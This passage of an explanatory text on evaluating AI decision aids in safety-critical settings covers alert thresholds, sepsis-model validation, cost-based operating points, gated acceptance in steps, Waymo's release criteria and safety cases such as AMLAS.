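| True alerts | 900 | 90 |
| False alerts | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 67% | 15% |

Staff at the two sites will probably respond differently to the next alert, because they have learned that alerts usually mean trouble at one site but not at the other. At the illustrative plant, two of the 50 abnormal events a year are dangerous. If the adviser labelled events as dangerous with these same rates, 43% of the events it flagged would be dangerous.

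This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the system moves, and often they don't.

### One sepsis model, many hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured its AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, while guessing gives 0.5. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Sepsis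 occurred in 7% of stays, so only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides' results differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise. A vendor's figure can therefore be correct but of little use to a hospital that defines cases differently. Later tests elsewhere also found that the model did poorly, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues' *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) in two county emergency departments.

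Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. It outperformed the old version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results broadly matched the vendor's figures. For each site, the researchers then found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

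| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Alerted patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory's results couldn't show how far below 60% it would fall. Some of the variation between sites may come from the retraining, since each site was in effect using a slightly different model.

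MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, but its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because far fewer of its patients without sepsis triggered one. Prevalence alone would have predicted the opposite. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those they catch in hospital, and that it does worse at specialist centres with complicated patients. A site therefore has to measure its error rates as well as its prevalence.

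The hospital also has to decide whether to count alerts by hospital stay or by prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version of Epic's model, without retraining it, at three hospitals around Boston. The model was in silent operation, running on live data without showing its output to the staff who would act on it. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model gave six false alerts for every true one when each hospital stay was counted once, and 24 when each prediction was counted separately. A hospital that allowed at most ten false alerts for each true one would pass the model on the first count and fail it on the second.

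Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for a few hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think early false alarms suppressed later alerts that mattered. A hospital should test the model with the silencing rule it intends to use.

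### What each mistake costs

A site that knows its error rates at every threshold still has to choose one. Suppose a model gives a case a probability p of being real. If staff act and the case is harmless, they incur the cost of a false alarm, F. If they don't act and the case is real, they incur the cost of a miss, M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

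p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives the rule:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, staff should act when the probability of a real case is above 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, they should act above 1%. People who find it hard to judge how bad a miss is can instead decide how many needless checks they would accept to catch one real case, as with the melanoma apps. Accepting nine gives the 10% threshold, and accepting 99 gives the 1% threshold.

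The harm from a miss depends on what else could catch the problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. A doctor may notice sepsis without an alert, so a missed alert often delays treatment rather than causing a death.

The same reasoning gives the two illustrative plants different thresholds. Suppose cutting the feed unnecessarily causes a loss of one unit and a severe release causes a loss of 99,000. At the plant with a trip that fails once in 1,000 demands, a missed dangerous event causes an average loss of 99 units, ignoring the loss from the trip's own shutdown. The operator should cut the feed whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. At the plant without a trip, a missed dangerous event causes the full loss of 99,000 units, so the threshold drops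 to about one in 100,000. No adviser could credibly show that the probability of danger in an abnormal event was that low, so the operator there should treat every abnormal event as dangerous.

The harm a false alarm does can depend on how many came before it. If staff begin to ignore alerts after the tenth false alarm of a shift, the eleventh does more harm than the first because it makes staff more likely to miss a real alert later.

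The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. If a model assigns 10% to cases that turn out to be real only 1% of the time, a site with a 1:9 cost ratio, which should act at 10%, will act far too often. Moving a model to a new site can cause this error. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a site where one case in ten is real and moves to a site where one in a hundred is, while real and harmless cases look the same as before. The odds of any given case being real are now 11 times lower, so a model output of 10% corresponds to a true probability of 1%. To act at a true 10%, the new site would have to set its threshold at an output of 55%. Epic's model needs a further step because its score isn't a probability. A hospital first has to find out how often patients with each score develop sepsis.

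Even with perfect probabilities, the rule only finds the operating point with the lowest expected loss, and that point may not be safe enough. If it gave the illustrative plant a joint failure probability of 0.06, the plant would have to reject it because its limit is 0.05.

### A procedure for the site

These considerations lead to six steps:

1. Collect local cases. Decide what counts as a real case before anyone looks at the scores, take every case from a fixed period, and split them at random into two sets.
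2. State the cost of each kind of error. Ask the people who would deal with the false alarms and, where possible, those who would suffer from the misses.
3. Choose the operating point on one set of cases. Discard any setting that breaks a safety limit, then take the cheapest of the rest.
4. Freeze that choice and test it on the other set. If it fails, collect new cases before trying again.
5. Check subgroups, such as age groups in a hospital, or night shifts and start-ups at a plant.
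6. Record who chose the operating point, when and why, and which alternatives they rejected. The supplier can advise, but the person who signs should be responsible for safety at the site.

Sometimes no setting in step 3 is good enough. If a model ranks cases badly, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other, but retraining can sometimes improve the ranking. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was only 0.60 when tested on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting it to local data raised the AUC to 0.75. A retrained model has to go through the test in step 4 like any other.

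At the threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 49%, still well below 67%. This gap alone doesn't justify a lower threshold for young patients, because sepsis was ten times rarer among them, and even a well-calibrated model with a single threshold will usually catch a smaller share of cases in a low-risk group. The hospital should check whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, and whether a miss does more harm in one of them. A difference in either risk or harm would be a good reason to set separate thresholds.

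### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied a procedure much like steps 3 and 4 to AI agents that audit patient records. For example, an agent might work out whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence. The hospital accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

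One study tested 16 systems on 750 cases. For each system, it used 375 cases to find the threshold that needed the least human review while meeting a reliability target, then tested the same threshold on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range met the target. At a target of 76%, GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% on the second set of cases but failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%.

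Choosing a threshold that only just meets the target on the first half of the cases is a poor strategy, because its success there is partly luck. Across the range of targets, 46% of the thresholds chosen this way met the target on fresh cases. When the researchers aimed five percentage points higher, 95% met the original target.

The results also show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much staff time a system will need. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help (72.8% and 72.5%), but at the 76% target GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

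No clinicians took part in the test. The researchers assumed that a clinician would resolve 90% of the reviewed cases correctly, so that:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × 0.90

The accepted verdicts were less than 90% accurate at every setting, so no combination could exceed 90%. A hospital that needed 95% could not reach it by sending more cases to people. The assumed reviewer accuracy may also be too high, since reviewers would get the cases that the agent found hardest, along with its wrong answer, which might persuade them. One system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would not have qualified if reviewers had been right 88% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues report the break-even reviewer accuracy for each system, which a hospital can compare with the accuracy of its own reviewers. The 76% target is meant to demonstrate the method and would be far too low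 for decisions about live patients.

The illustrative plant has the same kind of ceiling. Its operators fail in 10% of dangerous events without the adviser. Suppose the plant hides recommendations when the adviser's confidence is low, which happens in a fifth of dangerous events. Those events contribute 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the joint failure probability. That leaves 0.03 of the allowed 0.05 for the other four-fifths, so the operator and adviser together may fail in at most 3.75% of those events.

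### What happens when people guess

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested a chatbot designed to detect when people trust it too much or too little. It estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and intervenes if the two differ by more than a set limit. After pilot runs, the researchers used their judgement to set the limit at 0.08 for hiring tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.06 for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest.

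Fifteen people used the chatbot for 144 steps in all. At the chosen limits, it would have intervened on 103 of them, or 71.5%. The strictest limit triggered least often, because the gaps in the legal tasks happened to be smaller. Ding and colleagues recalculated the share of steps that would trigger at other limits:

| Limit | Hiring | Financial | Legal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
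| 0.08 | 69% | 78% | 54% | 67% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 58% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.30 | 8% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

One cause was that every session began beyond the limit. The researchers took the chatbot's initial trustworthiness, 0.925, from its score on a general knowledge test, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658.

Ding and colleagues propose tying the limit to the gaps that occur in each setting, or to the uncertainty in the estimates. Tying it to the gaps would stop the constant interventions, but a limit designed to trigger on a tenth of steps will do so even when nobody is at risk, so it still needs a link to harm. The experiment was small and nobody's safety depended on it, but a control room could easily make the same mistake with a limit on operators' trust. Replaying logged data at several limits, as the researchers did afterwards, takes little enough effort that a site could do it before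 switching the limit on.

### How local limits go wrong

A team that sets the limit for its own site can misuse that freedom without meaning to. If it sees the results first, it will tend to find reasons for a limit the system meets. The simplest protection is to write down the limit, the definition of a case and the method of analysis, and give a dated copy to someone outside the project before testing starts.

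The same problem arises more openly when a company relaxes the limit to fit the product. Suppose the illustrative plant's operators and adviser fail 5.7% of the time, and the project manager proposes raising the limit to 6%. The new limit would allow a severe release about every 8,300 years instead of every 10,000, although the plant has become no safer. The company should allow a change only if someone can identify an input to the calculation that was wrong or has changed, such as the failure rate of the trip, and can support the new figure with evidence.

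Showing how the decision changes with the inputs and limits makes such pressure easier to see. With two dangerous events a year, the pair with a joint failure probability of 0.041 meets the limit of 0.05. With three, the limit falls to 0.033 and the same pair fails. The managers should know that their approval depends on whether there are two events a year or three. In the clinical datasets that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined, moving the decision threshold changed the outcome for up to 49% of patients in one and 64% in another. When decisions are this sensitive to the threshold, choosing it requires a much better reason than convention.

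Many sites will also have too few cases. The plant's records for ten years contain about 20 dangerous events, enough for ten to choose an operating point and ten to test it. Even if the system catches all ten in the test, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The plant can add simulator exercises and records from similar plants if it checks that they resemble its own events. Bellibatlu and colleagues allow a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail, which makes sense for small samples as long as nobody treats "inconclusive" as a pass.

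Finally, if every site sets its own limits, outsiders may be unable to tell a good site from a lax one. Wong and colleagues could compare four health systems only because they used one definition of sepsis and one sensitivity for all four. Sites should also report their results using a shared definition and sensitivity, whatever threshold they use from day to day.

They also need a common minimum standard that no local calculation can override, and it should apply to the harm rather than to the alert threshold. For example, a company could require that severe releases happen less than once in 10,000 years on average at every plant. The example plants with and without a trip would still have very different limits, but an inspector could check both against the same requirement.

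## Gated acceptance: adding exposure and authority in steps

A site with well-justified limits still has to decide what to do when a system meets most of them and fails one. It could combine the results into a composite score, where good results make up for bad ones, or it could use gates. A gate is a decision point that a system must pass before it gets more exposure or authority, and good results elsewhere can't make up for failing it.

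Suppose a control-room adviser scores 0.99 for answering in time, 0.99 for diagnosing single faults and 0.40 for diagnosing two faults at once. Its average is 0.79, which passes a threshold of 0.75. Even if the third score is given a weight of 40%, the average is 0.754 and the adviser still passes. A gate that required any sensible minimum on the third score would stop it. It should be stopped, because operators facing a double fault would get wrong advice 60% of the time, however promptly it arrived.

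A clinical dataset shows the same pattern. RISED, a set of tests that Bellibatlu and colleagues propose for clinical AI, has four gates, and a system must pass all of them. This table covers three of the gates. For each, it lists one of the gate's two tests and the results for a model trained on 99,492 records of diabetes patients from American hospitals.

| Gate | What the test measures | Default limit | Result |
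|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that flip after small changes to the input | Under 5% | 0.04% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups of patients | 0.05 | 0.262 |
| Sensitivity | Patients whose classification changes when the decision threshold moves | 10% | 49.1% |

The fourth gate covers speed and the consistency of explanations. The model was more than a hundred times better than the reliability limit, and in a composite score that result could have hidden two serious failures. The reliability result is weaker than it looks, because the small changes were random noise rather than real changes in how hospitals record a diagnosis.

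A system passes a RISED gate only if its whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the limit. In one check, raising the reliability gate's limit from 5% to 7.5% changed a model's result from fail to pass. Good results elsewhere cannot compensate for a failed gate, as they could in an average, so its limit needs a stronger justification.

### Which properties deserve a gate

A property should have a gate if a failure could lead to serious harm however well the system does otherwise. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft proposal for certifying healthcare robots, gives the example of a robot that helps patients move from a bed to a wheelchair. Excellent navigation can't make up for failing to notice that a patient is falling. No level of performance can make up for breaking the privacy rules for filming patients, either.

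The illustrative plant should set gates for the joint failure limit, the two-minute limit on the adviser's answers, and the rule that the adviser must have no connection to the trip. It can trade off price, operators' satisfaction, and any speed beyond the two-minute requirement.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sensibly puts prescriptive tests before risk-based ones. A failure in any prescriptive test ends the evaluation, so only a system that passes them all goes on to the risk-based tests, which balance safety against cost or other aspects of performance.

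Several moderate risks can each pass a separate gate and still add up to too much. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) addresses this in a protocol for deciding which bank jobs to automate. After a check that automation would pay, a job must score below 0.70 on each of four risks, such as the loss of staff expertise, and then the weighted average of the four must be below 0.60. A job that scores 0.65 on every risk passes each gate but fails the final check. The weights are expert judgement, as the paper acknowledges, so another bank could reach a different answer.

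The plant can avoid weights by adding the probabilities of the three errors and putting one gate on the total, because all three are probabilities of the same harm. If each error had a separate gate of 0.035, then accepting wrong advice (0.032), mishandling right advice (0.0092) and failing to recover after rejecting wrong advice (0.0096) would all pass, although their total of 0.051 is over the limit of 0.05.

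Adding gates also raises the chance of rejecting a good system. If each of eight independent gates wrongly rejects 5% of good systems, a good system has a 34% chance of failing at least one. Extra gates don't make it easier for a dangerous system to get through, since it still has to pass the gate it ought to fail. But a site that often rejects good systems will come under pressure to ignore its gates, so it should use gates only where a failure matters.

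Finally, a gate needs a rule for passing it. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose five gates for military AI: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. They argue that a prototype can score highly on the usual nine-level scale of technology readiness, which was designed mainly for hardware, even if it fails on inputs unlike its training data. The five topics are well chosen, but Browne and Bailey accept that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. Until someone defines a minimum, two commanders could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

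### When raters can't agree on a score

Some properties matter but are hard to score consistently. Eide and Holt propose turning such a property into an operating restriction. At least three evaluators score each safety-critical property, and a statistic measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. For two raters the statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

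A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Eide and Holt use a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, and a similar statistic for three or more raters. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 0.80 for properties critical to safety or dignity, and at least 0.70 for other properties.

Eide and Holt (2026) work through a hypothetical case in a companion paper, *ARC-2*. Raters score how well a robot preserves a patient's dignity during a wheelchair transfer, and kappa is 0.58, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.75. The lower end is far below 0.80, so the robot gets no dignity score, and a person has to supervise that aspect of every transfer instead.

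Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything, because unsafe events are rare. If two raters each mark three of 100 transfers as unsafe, but only one transfer is on both lists, they agree on 96% of transfers, yet kappa is only 0.31. In this example the low value is a useful warning, since the raters agreed on only one of the five transfers that either considered unsafe. When kappa is low despite high agreement, Eide and Holt ask evaluators to publish the raw counts and a second statistic.

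If a property can't be scored, replacing the score with a restriction, such as human supervision, is better than dropping the property or inventing a precise score, provided the restriction works. If trained raters with a written guide can't agree on what dignity requires, one supervisor may not judge it well either. A supplier might also prefer promising supervision to passing a difficult test. The site should therefore accept supervision in place of a score only when someone can show that the supervisor can prevent the harm. A supervisor standing two metres away, for example, probably can't catch a falling patient.

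Even when raters can score a property, a test may provide too little evidence that the system has it. Eide and Holt allow no undetected dangerous falls, but their minimum test has only 15 simulated instability events. As they acknowledge, a robot that detects all 15 could still miss almost one in five such events. The robot therefore needs either a longer test or restrictions when it first enters service.

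The same method suits the adviser's explanations at the illustrative plant. If engineers can't agree on how good the explanations are, the plant can require operators to check a separate gauge before they act on any diagnosis of a faulty sensor. This check is easy to inspect and doesn't require a score.

### Six steps for the plant's adviser

The plant can arrange its gates so that each step adds some exposure or authority. In the table, "the pair" means the operator and the adviser together.

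| Step | Needed to start | Needed to move on | If the adviser fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid measurement | Written function, hazard list and limits | Engineers agree on the right response to each test event | Redefine the measure or restrict the use |
| Offline tests | Events the supplier hasn't seen | The adviser is wrong in no more than about 10% of them | Return it to the supplier |
| Simulator with operators | Final screens, procedures and training | A test planned in advance shows that the pair meets the limit of 0.05 | Redesign it or reduce its authority |
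| Silent operation | A live data feed that can't affect the controls or the trip | Errors and delays match earlier tests, and engineers can explain any surprise | Fix the cause and repeat the affected tests |
| Advice under restrictions | Someone on every shift who can switch the adviser off | Operators check advice as carefully as they did in the simulator | Return to silent operation |
| Normal use | Approval from someone outside the project | No further step, but monitoring continues | Return to restricted use |

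Valid measurement comes first because the other results are meaningless without it. The 10% in the offline step comes from the joint failure calculation. If operators accept 40% of wrong advice and mishandle 1% of right advice, an adviser that is wrong more than about 10% of the time will push the pair's failure rate above 0.05. The plant can estimate the operators' rates from a small pilot and correct them in the simulator. Offline tests don't occupy any operators, so the plant can use them to reject a poor adviser early with little effort.

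Silent operation then adds live data without letting the adviser influence the operator. It can reveal a mislabelled sensor, missing readings or slow answers during a flood of alarms. As in the earlier tests, engineers should decide the right response to each event before they see the adviser's. Silent operation can't show how operators respond to the advice, so it doesn't replace the simulator.

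Under restrictions, operators might see advice only on the day shift, on one unit and with a second person in the control room. If the plant extended the adviser to the night shift and a new unit in the same week, it would be hard to tell which change had caused a problem.

A German research project used a similar sequence for four driverless prototypes. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes five release stages. People first drove the vehicles by hand at up to about 5 km/h, then without that limit. In the third stage, the vehicles drove themselves with a safety driver as a fallback. The fourth stage was rehearsals without guests, and the last was a public demonstration on a test track in May 2023.

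Early in the project, the team agreed on the documents each stage would require, so anyone could see which missing item was holding up a release. An independent agency reviewed the safety work, and a committee decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The project reported better communication about risk between its teams. A single demonstration can't show that the process prevents accidents, but listing the required evidence in advance takes little effort, and the plant should do it too.

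### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo (2020) describes how the company expands to a new place or new conditions in three steps. People first drive the cars manually, then the software drives with a trained safety driver on board, and finally the software drives with nobody at the wheel. By September 2020, the software had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. New driverless services start with a small area and few trips, and engineers on call day and night can take all or part of the fleet off the road. Loba and colleagues point out that Waymo has not disclosed its specific requirements for removing the safety driver.

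*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria that Waymo uses before a release. Six mainly concern engineering and processes: system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, risk management, the worst plausible severity of each known bug, and the handling of problems in the field. The other six concern driving. Waymo compares how well the software avoids collisions that others cause with how well its model of an attentive driver does, and estimates how often its cars will crash. It also examines unnecessary stops, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injury.

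Waymo sets a target for each criterion before a review begins. The person responsible for each method reports the results, a steering committee recommends a decision, and a Safety Board of senior executives makes it. The Board can also limit the approval by excluding dense fog, releasing the software to a few cars first, or capping the total mileage and dividing it between cities. For example, if a company can show only that serious injuries occur at most once in a million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious injuries to at most 0.1.

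Waymo therefore increases exposure in steps, but its 12 criteria aren't strictly gates. Favarò and colleagues say that there is "no formal gating prioritization" among the criteria and that the decision rests on a qualitative judgement of all the results. A single event has sometimes blocked a whole release, although one failing indicator is seldom enough to show that the risk is unreasonable.

The paper argues that nobody can yet add up every kind of risk in a complex system, and that no single method covers them all. Relying on judgement is reasonable when criteria overlap or conflict. For example, a car that stops too readily may delay traffic but avoid some collisions. Judgement is harder to defend for severe injuries, where a minimum that nothing can offset would be clearer. Outsiders also can't check how much one result compensated for another, because the paper publishes no targets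 and all three levels of approval are inside the company.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to establish that a car is ready. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to eventually agree on minimum benchmarks. A plant that buys one adviser has far less data and fewer specialists than Waymo, so it should rely less on overall judgement and more on fixed gates.

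Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, use a related idea called a capability threshold. If tests show that a model could give serious help with something like a biological weapon, the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards before release or further development. Unlike the plant's gates, which stop a system that performs poorly, a capability threshold applies to a model that is too good at something harmful. Critics object that the threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely harm is or how much harm is tolerable, and that developers usually write their own thresholds, run many of the tests themselves and can revise the policy later. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may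 undermine it. Even so, if a developer publishes a threshold in advance, outsiders can hold the developer to it.

### The adviser at the simulator gate

At a joint failure probability of 0.041, the plant's operators and adviser have only an 8% chance of passing the 59-run test. If they fail, the company has shown neither that the pair is unsafe nor that it is safe enough, so the adviser must not go on to the later steps in its present form.

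The operators alone fail in 10% of dangerous events, which with the trip means one severe release in about 5,000 years, twice the tolerable rate. Even if they would do better with the adviser, this is a good reason to act quickly but not to skip the gate, because the company has other ways to reduce the risk. For example, if the trip failed once in 2,000 demands instead of once in 1,000, the plant would meet its tolerable rate without the adviser.

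One option is to restrict the adviser's use. The company could reduce the adviser's authority from advising to informing, so that it reports an unusual rise in pressure without naming a cause or a procedure. Alternatively, operators could record their own diagnosis before they see the recommendation and check a separate gauge if the two differ. Either change alters the operator's task, so the plant has to run the simulator test again, and the restricted use must still meet the limit.

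The other option is redesign. If a better screen reduced the share of wrong advice that operators accept from 40% to 10%, the joint failure probability would be:

0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.017

This figure, like the 0.041, is based on the assumption that operators who reject wrong advice then act correctly. The redesigned pair would have a 73% chance of passing the 153-run test that allows three failures, compared with 12% for the original. A redesign that brings the failure rate further below the limit therefore helps far more than repeating the test with the same screen.

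### How gates fail

The easiest way to defeat a gate is to repeat the test until the system passes. If a system has a probability q of passing one attempt, and each attempt uses new events, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

For the 59-run test, this gives:

| Joint failure probability | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, exactly at the limit | 5% | 14% | 39% |
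| 0.057, over the limit | 3% | 9% | 27% |

This can happen without cheating, because a team may honestly blame each failure on a tired operator or an unrealistic scenario and ask for a fresh start. The plant should log every attempt, including any the team abandons after an early failure, and decide beforehand how many it will allow. To allow two attempts while keeping the total risk of wrongly passing a system at the limit to 5%, it can require 72 clean runs in each instead of 59. If the team redesigns the adviser, the new test must use unseen events. Otherwise the adviser may pass only because the team has fixed how it handles the old ones.

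A step can also be too short to show anything about rare harm. The plant averages two dangerous events a year. If they occur independently, there is a 37% chance that six months of silent operation will include none, and a 14% chance that a full year will. Collecting 59 dangerous events would take about 30 years. Six months would include about 25 abnormal events, enough to find problems with the data feed but too few for a precise error rate. The plant should therefore end the step after a set number and variety of events, including at least one start-up, rather than on a fixed date.

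Months without an accident are even weaker evidence. If the operators and the adviser failed in every dangerous event, the trip would still prevent a release in about 99.8% of years, so a year of restricted use without a release would be almost no evidence that the pair is reliable. The number of trip activations is much more informative. With a joint failure probability of 0.041, the trip should activate about once in 12 years, so two activations in the first year would be a good reason to stop.

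Pressure to advance can weaken a gate even when nobody changes its limit. By the time a project reaches the simulator, the company may have paid for the adviser, announced a launch date and planned savings around it. The project manager then has a strong incentive to treat an inconclusive result as good enough. The company should tie the launch date and the supplier's final payment to passing the gate. The person who approves the next step should not be responsible for the schedule, and should have to give written reasons for going ahead but need no special justification for waiting.

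Gated acceptance is of little use if nobody has the authority to withdraw it after a system has passed. Sometimes an outside authority does this. Loba and colleagues report that California suspended the driverless testing permit of Cruise, another robotaxi company, in October 2023 after a major incident. Plant operators can't wait for a regulator while the pressure is rising, so the shift supervisor needs the authority to switch the adviser off without asking the project team, and should practise doing it.

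The plant must also be able to run safely without the adviser. If the company cuts operators as soon as restricted use begins, switching the adviser off may leave too few people to handle an upset, and supervisors will hesitate to switch it off. At least until the system has passed the last gate, the company should maintain its staffing level and keep training operators to work without the adviser. It should include the cost of both in the cost of the project.

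## Arguing for acceptance and reopening it when things change

By the last gate, the illustrative plant has simulator results, timings, a hazard log and months of silent operation. Somebody now has to decide whether this evidence is enough to justify using the adviser. Engineers usually set out the reasoning in a safety case. They make a claim about the system in its operating conditions, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. They also list the assumptions behind the argument and the doubts that remain. Many draw the argument as a diagram in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, but a page of text can serve the same purpose.

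### A short safety case for the plant

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the company has redesigned the adviser's screen so that operators accept only 10% of wrong advice, and that the operators and adviser have then passed the 153-run simulator test with one failure. The top claim is that, with the adviser in use on the listed units, severe releases happen no more than once in 10,000 years on average. Three smaller claims support it.

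| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant has at most two dangerous events a year | Ten years of records, with 20 such events | Materials and equipment stay the same | Bad advice could make a harmless event dangerous |
| The operator and adviser together fail in at most 5% of them | One failure in 153 simulator runs, with late responses counted as failures | The simulated events resemble real ones | Operators may take more care when trainers are watching |
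| The trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands, even after a joint failure | Test records, a separate sensor and wiring, and a ban on switching the trip off on the adviser's recommendation | Maintenance continues as planned | The trip and the adviser may share a weakness that nobody has found |

The argument is the multiplication from which the plant derived its limit:

2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0001 severe releases a year

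Writing the case down shows weaknesses that a manager who read only the top claim would miss. Twenty events in ten years are consistent with a true rate between 1.2 and 3.1 a year. At 3.1 a year, the limit on joint failures would fall from 0.05 to 0.032. One failure in 153 runs rules out joint failure probabilities above about 0.031, so the pair would still pass, but with almost no margin.

### A method for the learned part

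The plant's case treats the adviser as a single block. A supplier needs a more detailed argument about how it built the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide this work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that a developer can test on a model.
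3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. Install it in the real system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with an argument pattern that the developer fills in with its own evidence. In the example for the second stage, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. "Identify" is too vague for a model that draws boxes on images, so the requirement becomes that no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. A reviewer can then ask whether 10% is tight enough for the car to brake in time.

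In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues treat the plant's acceptable level of risk as an input rather than setting it. It may come from an existing system, a standard or the judgement of experts and users. They also want developers to account for the people who work with the model, including their tendency to trust automation too much.

The method produces a lot of material. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. The method also has a limited scope. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with traditional models, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models. If the plant's adviser is built on a language model trained by somebody else, the adviser's supplier may know too little about the training data to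 complete the third stage. The supplier should record this as a doubt and rely more on tests of the finished adviser.

Little is known about whether such guidance prevents accidents. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), which publishes comparable objectives for autonomous systems, admits that its objectives still have much more support from theory than from practice.

### Arguing from two kinds of criteria

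Kläs and colleagues propose splitting the safety case for an AI component into two branches near the top, one to argue that the developer has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and the other to argue that the component meets a numerical target.

Each branch covers a gap in the other, because a developer can do everything practicable and still have a model that is too dangerous to use, while a careless developer can meet a target that is too easy. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning against an operator error whose risk is so low that people have always accepted it. Even a warning that often fails to sound would be better than none, so its target could be very lenient, but the developer should still make any cheap improvement.

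Design and training choices belong in the ALARP branch, while statistical tests on fresh data belong in the target branch. At the plant, displaying the raw readings beside each recommendation supports the ALARP argument, and the 153 simulator runs support the target argument. Separating the two helps buyers, because suppliers often describe a careful development process when asked how often the product fails.

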